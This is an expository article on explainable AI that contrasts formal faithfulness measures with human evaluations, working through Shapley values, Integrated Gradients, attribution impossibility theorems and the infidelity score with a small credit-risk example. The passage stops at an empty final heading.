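# Formal measures of faithfulness and human measures of explanation, and why they diverge

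## Two ways to test an explanation of a model's output

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A model is a function, fitted to data, that turns an input into an output. The input consists of features, such as the entries on a loan application, the words of a film review or the pixels of a photograph, and the output may be a category, a probability or a score. Large neural networks contain millions of fitted numbers, and a loan officer who inspected them would still not know why one applicant received a high risk score. An explanation is information, given to the officer along with the score, about how the input led to it. Researchers call this explanation local because it concerns one output, whereas a global explanation describes how the model behaves over all its inputs.

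*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining the output of any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). In its example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME shows the doctor a short list of symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Such a list is an attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. For an image, software usually displays the attribution as a heatmap, with colour over the pixels. A rationale selects some of the features without giving them numbers, for instance by highlighting words in a review. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that the two forms are close in practice, because developers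 commonly make a rationale by keeping the few features with the highest attributions. Language models can also write a self-explanation, a prose account of why they gave an answer.

The number assigned to a feature has meaning only in comparison with a case in which that feature is absent. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) include this comparison in their definition of attribution in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Given a model F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a second input x′, an attribution is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the output F(x), relative to x′. They argue that people do something similar when they blame an outcome on a cause and implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened otherwise. For an image classifier, they use an all-black image as x′. Other methods average over many inputs from the training data instead. Whatever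 represents absence is usually called the reference, or baseline, and two references can lead to different numbers for the same output.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

One can ask whether an attribution matches the model, meaning whether the features with large numbers really drive the output. One can also ask what people learn from it, such as whether a doctor who has read the list of symptoms can better predict the model's output for the next patient. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that bear on these questions. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a separate component, trained on human-written explanations, produces a text to go with each decision. The text may be plausible,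 but nothing in the design ensures that it reflects how the model reached the decision. They worry most about readers who act on such texts. A judge, for example, might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with reasons, and believe that the model relied on those reasons.

Researchers define faithfulness differently. Jacovi and Goldberg define it in terms of the model's reasoning process, and Shanklin and colleagues in terms of its behaviour for a particular input. Behaviour is much easier to test, since a tester can change the input and record the new output. Inferring reasoning from behaviour requires a further assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg find beneath much of the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They state this assumption without defending it, and it is easy to doubt, since two programs can compute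 the same function by different steps. Sundararajan and colleagues nevertheless make a related demand, that attribution methods give identical attributions to any two networks with equal outputs for all inputs, however differently the networks are built. On this view, faithfulness is accuracy about behaviour, which most formal measures are designed to assess.

A formal measure is a test that a computer can run using only the model and the explanation. Some formal measures are based on axioms, which are properties that an attribution method must have for every model. The completeness axiom, for example, requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the output and its value at a reference input. Other formal measures change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Deleting the three words that an attribution ranks highest, for instance, should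 change the output substantially. A human measure depends on what people say or do after they read the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should be kept out of tests of faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful would not need the explanation. A person can report only whether the explanation agrees with the reasons he or she would have expected. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, make the same point with a classifier that labels a picture as a bird. A heatmap that looks sensible may come from a sound model and a faithful method, or from a flawed model and a method that hides the flaw. If the heatmap looks strange, the fault may lie with the model or with the method. A viewer who judges by looks reaches the right conclusion in only one of these four cases, when model and method are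 both sound.

The argument rules out asking people to judge faithfulness, but researchers can still measure what people learn from an explanation and check that against the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and some input will always expose a mismatch. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and over which inputs.

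### Levels of evaluation

The usual classification of tests of explanations comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which distinguishes levels of evaluation by who takes part and what they do.

- In application-grounded evaluation, the people who would use the system carry out the real task, or part of it. Doctors diagnose patients with the model's help, and the researcher sees whether the explanations lead to better diagnoses. A fair baseline is how much explanations written by other people would have helped.
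- In human-grounded evaluation, lay participants do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. They may choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output.
- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no participants. The researcher computes some formal property as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

Human measures belong to the application-grounded and human-grounded levels, and formal measures to the functionally grounded level, which includes more than faithfulness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts the computable properties of explanations into robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity. Compactness is meant to capture the effort a reader must make, but its formulas measure the size of the explanation, so a short explanation scores well even if nobody understands it.

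Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that functionally grounded tests are most appropriate for a class of models that researchers have already validated, for example with human participants. They considered it an open problem which proxies suit which real tasks, and proposed to study it by collecting results for many methods on many real tasks in one large table. Most of the field did not follow this approach. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use metrics without human participants, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, examined 18,254 papers on explainable AI and identified 128 that tested explanations with people, or 0.7%.

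The true share is probably higher, because Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and would have missed a paper that describes its user study only in the main text. They cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five evaluated with users. Even by that figure, most proposals for explaining models to people are published without being tested on people.

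### Where the two traditions began

LIME was the earliest of several well-known attribution methods that appeared within about a year of each other. It treats the model as a black box. To explain one output, it removes parts of the input at random, for example by dropping words from a text, and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model with few features to these records, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. The linear model must behave like the real one on inputs close to the original, a standard Ribeiro and colleagues call local fidelity. Both kinds of test were present from the start, because they also ran experiments in which non-experts used LIME to pick which of two classifiers would work better on new data.

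Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all explain an output as a base value plus one number per feature. Among explanations of this form, only the one that uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a total, satisfies three properties they considered desirable. Their argument for their method, SHAP, is mathematical, but they also reported user studies and said that its values agreed better with human intuition than those of earlier methods.

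Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, gave the clearest reason for relying on axioms. They looked for an empirical test but found none that could tell a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an artefact of the test. If a tester scrambles the pixels that an attribution ranks highest and the classifier's score drops, those pixels may have mattered, or the score may have dropped only because the network had never seen such an unnatural image. Checking whether the high-ranking pixels fall inside a box that a person drew around the object is also unreliable, because a network may legitimately use the surroundings. In their image of a cabbage butterfly, for example, part of the attribution falls on the leaf.

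The other tradition starts from how people explain things to each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017; journal version 2019) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller complained that most work in explainable AI relied on the researchers' own intuition of what a good explanation is. In the literature he surveyed, explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. They are also selective, because people pick one or two causes out of very many, with certain biases. Finally, they are social, because the explainer fits them to what the listener already believes. Miller adds that citing probabilities satisfies people less than citing causes.

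Attributions fit parts of Miller's account well. A reference is a kind of contrast, and LIME limits the number of features it shows. But the developer chooses the reference, while in Miller's account the contrast is the one the listener has in mind, and the two may differ. Someone who was refused a loan may want to know why a neighbour got one, but receive attributions computed against the average borrower. A formal measure that takes the developer's reference as given will not detect this mismatch.

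### What each human measure can show

Human measures differ considerably, and results on one do not carry over to another. The most common in work on language is plausibility, which researchers measure either by asking people to rate how convincing an explanation is or by scoring its agreement with an explanation that a person wrote or highlighted. Suh and colleagues did not count the second method as validation with humans, because nobody reads the explanation being tested. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, criticises researchers who use either method for paying little attention to whether the judges are experts and for treating one human explanation as the standard when several would be valid.

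A high score from human raters shows that people would accept the reasons, but it cannot show that the model used them. With a bad model, a high score may even be a bad sign. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The explanation was useful because its implausible reasons exposed this flaw. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

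Rated clarity is the reader's own report of whether an explanation is clear or helps them understand. A designer can use it to learn that a display confuses people, but it is weak evidence of understanding. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, cite the psychologist Ellen Langer's 1978 finding that people are satisfied with information that only has the form of an explanation. Suh and colleagues found that many of the 128 papers with human studies asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no.

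Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared people's ratings of explanations with how well they could predict a model's output. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", then predicted the model's output for an altered input. In the text task, a rise in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Hase and Bansal note that this does not prove there is no relationship.

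Confidence is a reader's stated certainty about their own prediction or decision. It matters in its own right because people who feel sure are likely to act, but they may be wrong to feel sure. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants' confidence in their performance was negatively associated with how well they did. Trust can also be misplaced. In a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, also cited there, participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when the explanations were misleading than when they revealed the bias.

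Simulatability is how well a reader of an explanation can predict the model's outputs. In forward simulation, the participant sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, as Hase and Bansal ran it, the participant sees an input, the model's output and the explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. Simulatability is the human measure closest to faithfulness because predictions are scored against the model's actual outputs.

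Testing whether people can predict a model's output from an explanation requires careful design. LIME displays the model's predicted probability, so a participant asked to predict the output that LIME explained can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on inputs other than the explained ones. They measured each person's accuracy before and after the explanations, and made sure the model was wrong on half the inputs so that guessing the true label would not help. With these precautions, five explanation methods clearly improved accuracy in very few cases. The experiment had only 32 students, and the margins of error were wide.

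A gain in simulatability shows that the explanation carried usable information about the model. A lack of gain is harder to interpret, because the explanation may have been unfaithful, or faithful but badly understood. Researchers have also begun to replace the human readers with language models, which are cheaper. The test is then no longer a human measure, and the simulator can bypass the explanation, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

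How well people perform a real task with an explanation is the measure closest to what explanations are for, and it can't be inferred from simulatability, which is how well people can predict the model's output. Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals along with a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content exceeded a given percentage and was right three times out of four. One group predicted the AI's decision, and another made the decision themselves with the AI's help. The prediction group trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar meals. The decision group trusted and preferred explanations that listed the main ingredients, although they caught the AI's errors better with the similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to pay attention to the AI, which they may not do when making their own decisions.

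An explanation that helps users perform well on a real task is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would show what the model relied on.

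### A small credit model

With a neural network, nobody can write down the correct explanation and compare others with it. Shanklin and colleagues use an imaginary credit model that is simple enough to see whole. Slightly adapted, it has four features, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0) in an application: a short credit history (H), high utilisation, meaning that the applicant already uses much of the credit available (U), a delinquency, or missed payment (D), and recent inquiries by other lenders (Q). The output is a risk score:

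risk = risk at the reference + 4 × H × U + 3 × D + 2.5 × Q

The score is in log-odds of default, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the borrower defaults and the probability that they don't, so a higher score is worse for the applicant. The reference is an application with none of the four features. A delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. A short history and high utilisation add 4 together, but neither adds anything alone. The applicant in the example has all four features, so the score is 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5 above the reference. An attribution for this applicant must give each of the four features a number, but the formula contains only three numbers, so any method needs a rule for dividing the 4 between short history and high utilisation.

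## Shapley values: what the axioms guarantee and what readers infer

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Researchers apply it to explanations by treating the features as players and the model's output as the proceeds. In the credit model, the rule determines how to divide the 4 that a short history and high utilisation produce together.

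The rule starts from a value function v, which gives a number v(S) for every set S of features. In the credit model, v(S) is the score, relative to the reference, of an application that has only the features in S. This value is 0 for history alone, 4 for history and utilisation together, and 9.5 for all four features.

### Four axioms and one solution

Shapley's rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of all the features together minus the value of none. In explainable AI this axiom usually goes by the name of completeness.
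- Symmetry: if two features add the same amount to every set that lacks both, they get equal shares.
- The null-player axiom: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, a feature's share in it is the sum of its shares in those two.

No other rule satisfies all four. To apply it, put the features in some order, add them one at a time, and note how much v changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For feature i among n features, the formula is

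φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

In the credit model, history adds 4 if utilisation is already present and nothing if it is not. Utilisation comes before history in half of the 24 orders, so history gets an attribution of 2, and utilisation gets 2 by the same reasoning. The delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5 in every order, so those are their attributions. The four attributions add up to 9.5.

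Once the value function v is fixed, the axioms allow only one answer, because v can be written as a sum of pieces and the axioms determine how each piece is shared. Each piece belongs to one group of features and contributes a fixed amount when the whole group is present, and nothing otherwise. Game theorists call these amounts Harsanyi dividends, and *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula that recovers them from any value function. The credit formula already has this form, with a piece of 4 for history and utilisation, a piece of 3 for the delinquency and a piece of 2.5 for the inquiries. Within a piece, features outside the group are null players and get nothing. Features inside it are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares add up to the piece's amount. By linearity, a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its shares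 across all the pieces.

Symmetry is easy to overlook. A rule that always added history before utilisation would give history 0 and utilisation 4 but still satisfy the other three axioms. Symmetry doesn't follow from the properties Lundberg and Lee listed for SHAP, though they thought it did. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed this in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* with a similar fixed-order rule.

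### Reading a share as an effect

Suppose the lender refuses the applicant and gives them the four numbers. A longer history would lower the score by 4, from 9.5 to 5.5, because the joint term disappears when either feature does. But an applicant who sees "short history: 2" will probably conclude that it would lower the score by only 2. Lower utilisation alone would also lower the score by 4, and so would both changes together. The shares for these two features therefore add up to the effect of changing both, but each understates the effect of changing one alone. The ranking is also misleading, because the delinquency has the largest share but removing it would lower the score by only 3.

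The applicant's reading would be correct for a different model. Here are three rules for how history and utilisation could affect the score, with the rest of the formula unchanged:

| Points for short history and high utilisation | Shapley value of short history | Fall in the score if only the history changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 if both are present | 2 | 4 |
| 2 for each | 2 | 2 |
| 4 if at least one is present | 2 | 0 |

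All three models give this applicant the same four attributions. A reader who expects a fall of 2 has assumed the middle row, where effects add up. Shapley values are the coefficients of an additive model that approximates the value function under a particular weighting, so this reader has mistaken the approximation for the model itself.

Readers can make a similar error with a share of zero. Another applicant has a short history but low utilisation. Because low utilisation is also the reference value, utilisation gets a share of zero, even though a rise in it would add 4 to the score. None of the four axioms concerns what happens when one feature changes and the others stay the same.

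### Many value functions, many Shapley values

The axioms fix the division for a given v but do not determine v. A lender might reasonably use a typical applicant as the reference instead of a spotless one. If the typical applicant has high utilisation and none of the other three features, the Shapley values become history 4, utilisation 0, delinquency 3 and inquiries 2.5. They still add up to 9.5 and satisfy every axiom, but the applicant learns the right effect for history and a badly wrong one for utilisation.

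Sundararajan and Najmi compared several ways of building v from a model:

- A single reference input supplies the values of the absent features, as in the credit example.
- Many reference inputs take turns, and v is the average output over them.
- v is the average output over cases in the data that share the known features with the input, which is a conditional expectation.

Sundararajan and Najmi concluded that the versions give such different results that the uniqueness theorem is "meaningless" as a reason for choosing one of them. They also saw some use in the freedom to choose. If the reference has the same values as the applicant for features the applicant can't change, such as age, those features get zero attribution and the explanation covers only what the applicant could act on.

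Conditional expectations can give credit to features that the model ignores. In one of their examples, the model's output is y², and a second feature x plays no part in it. In the data, x equals 5 only in the rare case where y also equals 5, so anyone who learns that x is 5 knows that the output is 25. The average output is about 2.5, and x receives half of the difference, 11.25. The axioms still hold for v, but the null-player axiom no longer guarantees zero attribution for features that the model ignores. For a linear model that used three of ten features in data from 442 diabetes patients, the conditional version also gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

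Averaging over references avoids this but has its own problem. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dilemma in which the conditional approach requires a further model of how the features are related, while the alternative feeds the model inputs unlike any in its data, on which its outputs may be arbitrary. In *Unifying*-style software, the choice is often made by default. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but in practice approximated them by treating absent features as independent of known ones.

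Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend Shapley values by arguing that the right version depends on the purpose. A person who was refused a loan wants to know about the lender's model, so features that the model ignores should get no credit. A biologist who trains a model to find genes that matter in leukaemia wants to learn about the disease, so credit should spread to related genes that the model left out. The conditional version spreads credit this way, and in a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, it recovered more of the 40.

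The loan experiment used a logistic regression trained on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. It reset up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. Rankings from the version that ignores correlations lowered the log-odds far more. This was certain in advance because, in a linear model, that version gives feature i the value βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is its coefficient and μᵢ its average, which is exactly how much the output falls when xᵢ returns to the average. The experiment therefore supports choosing this version for linear models, where readers are right to take a feature's share as its effect. No actual applicants took part.

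Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed for neural networks, extends the same idea to features that vary continuously. The method moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the input x and accumulates the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

For the credit formula, extended to fractional values, it also gives 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. For other functions the two methods disagree. If the output is the smaller of two numbers, the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the second number, which is the smaller one all along the line. The Shapley formula gives each number one half. (The published version of this example has 2.5 and −1.5, which is an arithmetical slip.)

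A uniqueness theorem is weak evidence for any one method, because each method has its own. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that Shapley values with a single reference are the only attributions that satisfy a certain list of axioms, and that replacing one axiom makes Integrated Gradients the only choice. The replacement axiom requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values whenever the output depends only on their sum and the reference is zero. Hiraki and colleagues have a uniqueness theorem for another rule, which they designed because exact Shapley values require 2ⁿ evaluations of v, more than a billion for 30 features.

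### The impossibility theorem

The credit example is a single case that a more careful reader might handle correctly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) asks more generally whether any way of reading such attributions works for every model. It cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion "had no effect" on patients' survival. The same inference fails for the applicant with low utilisation.

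Their reader wants to know how the output behaves when one feature j moves by up to a distance δ from its current value. The reader tests a null hypothesis, for instance that the output rises with j, against an alternative, for instance that it falls. The reader sees only the attributions for this input and may use any rule for rejecting the null hypothesis, including one that involves a coin toss. Specificity is the probability that the reader keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the reader rejects it when the alternative is true. Each is the lowest value over all models that fit the relevant hypothesis. A reader who ignores the attributions and rejects with probability 0.3 has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. The two always sum to 1 for a reader who guesses, and would sum to 2 for a perfect rule.

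The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity. Completeness here means that the attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output over the reference distribution. The linearity condition applies when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, and requires feature j's attribution to be the same as if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients satisfies both conditions under mild smoothness conditions, and so does SHAP in its usual implementation. The linearity condition is narrower than Shapley's linearity axiom, and follows from that axiom and his null-player axiom together.

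There are also two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the reference distribution must put some weight outside the interval the reader asks about. When the reference is the training data, a single training example outside the interval is enough. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that, for any behaviour inside the interval, it contains models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

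Under these conditions, specificity plus sensitivity is at most 1 for every rule. Without further knowledge about the model, a reader of the attributions can't be sure of doing better than guessing.

Two models show how the proof works. Suppose a risk score depends only on utilisation, now measured as a percentage. The applicant is at 50%, the reference is 0%, and the question is what a change of up to 5 percentage points would do. In model A, the score rises slowly from 3 at 0% to 4 at 45%, then steeply to 6 at 55%. In model B, it rises from 3 at 0% to 6 at 45%, then falls to 4 at 55%. Both models score the applicant at 5, so completeness forces an attribution of 5 − 3 = 2 in both, even though paying off a little debt lowers the score in model A and raises it in model B.

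The general proof constructs such a pair for any two behaviours, using models that depend only on feature j. By linearity and completeness, j's attribution is then the output at the input minus the average output over the reference distribution. Some of that distribution lies outside the interval, where the model can be a straight line of any slope. Changing that slope can move the average, and therefore the attribution, to any number without changing the behaviour inside the interval. One can therefore build a model for each hypothesis and give both an attribution of zero. If a reader who sees zero rejects the null hypothesis with probability h, specificity is at most 1 − h and sensitivity is at most h.

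Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two tasks that people use attributions for. One is recourse, where an applicant needs to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better output. The other is detecting spurious features, where a developer needs to know, for example, whether an X-ray classifier reacts to a watermark on the film. In both tasks, attributions from a complete and linear method are not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

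### Trained models and direct queries

A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They took one-feature models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is random. This family is not rich enough for the theorem to apply. Under their conditions on the reference, the attribution had the opposite sign to the slope at the input for at least a quarter of the models but fewer than half.

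They then trained ten neural networks, from different random starting points, on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, E. coli proteins and the age of abalone) and three were collections of small images. For each dataset they drew 20 test examples and computed attributions by SHAP, Integrated Gradients and three local methods. To find the true answer, they varied one feature across 20 values, up to 10% of its range above or below its original value. For recourse, the reader predicted that raising the feature would raise the output if its attribution exceeded a threshold. For spurious features, the reader used only the attribution's size. They tried 40 thresholds and plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms.

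The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients lay near the line for random guessing in almost all experiments. The local methods (the plain gradient, an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LIME) did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On the images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for a local slope to be informative. They gave no summary figure for each curve, so the size of the gap is hard to state. Their networks were small, with accuracies between 80% and 100% on the four tabular classification datasets.

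For very small changes, the theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the input. In the pair of models above, the slope at 50% is +0.2 per point in model A and −0.2 in model B, which answers the applicant's question. For any differentiable model, the slope gives the right answer if the change is small enough, because it depends only on the model's behaviour near the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients stay unreliable however small the change, because they also depend on outputs at the reference. Over larger changes the gradient can also fail, because the slope may change.

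Testing the model directly is more dependable. To check for a spurious feature, Bilodeau and colleagues vary it at random, run the model on each altered input, and conclude that the feature matters if the output ever moves by more than a set amount. This never raises a false alarm, and the chance of missing a real effect shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows. They assume a limit on how steeply the output can change. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by over 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. One run of the model answers the credit applicant's question about history, with an output of 5.5.

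How much the theorem matters depends on what the reader knows. If the model is linear, a reader who knows how far the applicant is from the average can recover the coefficient from βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). The theorem also concerns a reader with attributions for a single input, and someone who compares many inputs has more information. The axioms do not contradict each other, since SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, although *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) summarises the theorem as showing that they do. The theorem shows that these two properties alone are not a reason to trust an inference about the effect of changing a feature.

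### Correlated features and retrained models

Caraker and colleagues proved a different impossibility result, about ranking features by their overall importance in a model. They want a ranking that is faithful (it agrees with the model's attributions), stable (retraining the model doesn't change it) and complete (it ranks one feature of every pair above the other). This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

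The three demands conflict when features are correlated, because training can then produce equally good models that rely on different members of the correlated group. In an example from Caraker and colleagues, one model ranks income above the ratio of debt to income, and a retrained one reverses them. No fixed ranking that puts one feature above the other can agree with both models. The proof is four lines long, and they checked it by computer. They write that across 20 retrainings of a credit model on the same data, SHAP can put either feature first about half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

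Their estimates of how uneven the attributions become are rougher. For gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees in sequence, the theory predicts that at a correlation of 0.9 the favoured feature gets 5.3 times the weight of the other, but the ratio they measured with the simplest trees was 2.0.

The result applies to attribution in general. Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP computes correct Shapley values for each model, so a ranking that changes with retraining can still be perfectly faithful to each model. Readers go wrong when they take the ranking for a fact about borrowers, or about the lender's policy, that would survive retraining. As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues average the attributions of many retrained models, which leaves interchangeable features tied. With 25 models, averaging brought reversals below 1%. The average describes what the training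 procedure tends to produce. It is less useful to an applicant whom one particular model refused, because the other 24 never scored the application.

### The cost of linearity

Another 2026 result traces part of the problem to the linearity axiom. A value function for four features consists of 16 numbers, and the Shapley values reduce them to four, so some very different value functions must have the same attributions. Linearity makes them easy to find, because adding a value function whose Shapley values are all zero leaves the attributions unchanged. The difference between any two of the three credit rules in the table is such a function.

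Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, studied how this affects rankings. Their test, the inclusion score, adds the features one at a time from the highest-ranked down and sums the outputs along the way, so a good ranking raises the output early. They proved that, with three or more features, one can alter a value function so that its Shapley values stay the same but the best orders change. In the credit rule where 4 points apply if both features are present, the Shapley ranking (delinquency, inquiries, then the other two) has the best possible inclusion score, 23.5. In the rule where 4 points apply if at least one is present, the same ranking scores 27.5, but an order that begins with history and ends with utilisation scores 30.

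In a second example, with four players, Shapley values give the best possible ranking for each of two value functions but the worst possible ranking for their sum. Li and colleagues found this example immediately by random search.

They then designed methods that give up linearity and efficiency but keep the other axioms. Each fits an additive function to the value function by minimizing some measure of error. They compared these methods and one existing nonlinear method with 11 linear ones, including the Shapley value, on 12 datasets with small tree models. A nonlinear method had the highest average inclusion score on ten datasets, often by a narrow margin, and no single method was best on every dataset. Inclusion scores are a formal measure, so the experiment does not show whether a person would understand a model better from the new attributions.

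### Defences of Shapley values

Some of the sharpest critics of SHAP defend Shapley values themselves. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes SHAP's failures to its value function and proposes another that draws on logic-based explanations. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys this work and methods for computing the corrected scores. Changing the value function answers the complaint that SHAP assigns importance to the wrong features, but it can't remove the misreading in the credit example, because the corrected scores are still Shapley values, which divide a joint contribution equally among the features that produce it.

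In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the more modest position that every attribution method rests on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, and argue that the question of which explanation is correct usually has no answer until the assumptions are stated. Their checklist asks researchers to report choices such as the value function and the reference. Reporting these would help a specialist see why one lender's software gives history 2 and another's gives it 4. The refused applicant would still need to be told that the 2 is half of a joint effect, and that changing either feature would remove the whole effect.

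## Infidelity and other scores that compare an explanation with the model

Axioms constrain an attribution method for all models, whereas most other formal measures test one explanation of one output by changing the input. Subhash and colleagues point out that a list of attributions does not by itself predict the output for any input, so the tester must decide how to turn the attributions into a prediction. The tester must also choose which changes to try. Scores based on different choices can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

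### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a linear forecast. Let wᵢ be the weight that the explanation gives to one unit of feature i, and let I be a random list of amounts to subtract from the features. The infidelity of w is

infidelity(w) = E[ ( w · I − [F(x) − F(x − I)] )² ]

The product w · I = w₁I₁ + … + wₙIₙ is the drop in output the explanation predicts, and F(x) − F(x − I) is the actual drop. E averages over perturbations I drawn from a distribution the tester chooses. Lower scores are better, and a perfect prediction scores 0.

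An attribution, as used so far, is a feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the reference. In the credit model, each feature goes from 1 to 0 when the tester removes it, so its weight and attribution are equal. For the applicant with all four features, the Shapley values are 2 for short history, 2 for high utilisation, 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries. The single-removal values, which measure how far the score falls when only that feature is removed, are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 in the same order.

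Suppose the tester removes one feature at a time, each equally often. The Shapley values underestimate the fall in the score by 2 for both history and utilisation and are exact for the other two features, so their infidelity is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2. The single-removal values have an infidelity of 0. If the tester instead removes all four features at once, the score falls by 9.5. The Shapley values add up to 9.5, so their infidelity is 0. The single-removal values add up to 13.5, which is 4 too high, so their infidelity is 16.

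| What the tester removes | Shapley values (2, 2, 3, 2.5) | Single-removal values (4, 4, 3, 2.5) | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 2 | 0 | (4, 4, 3, 2.5), scoring 0 |
| All four together | 0 | 16 | Any that adds up to 9.5, scoring 0 |
| Each feature with probability ½ | 2 | 4 | (2.4, 2.4, 3.4, 2.9), scoring 1.2 |

Infidelity can therefore identify a faithful attribution only after someone has chosen the perturbations, much as the Shapley axioms determine an attribution only after someone has chosen a value function. But the choice of perturbations is easier to relate to what a reader expects from an explanation. For example, an applicant who reads "short history: 2" may expect a longer history to lower the score by 2. Infidelity tests that prediction when the perturbations change one feature at a time.

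### The attribution with the lowest infidelity

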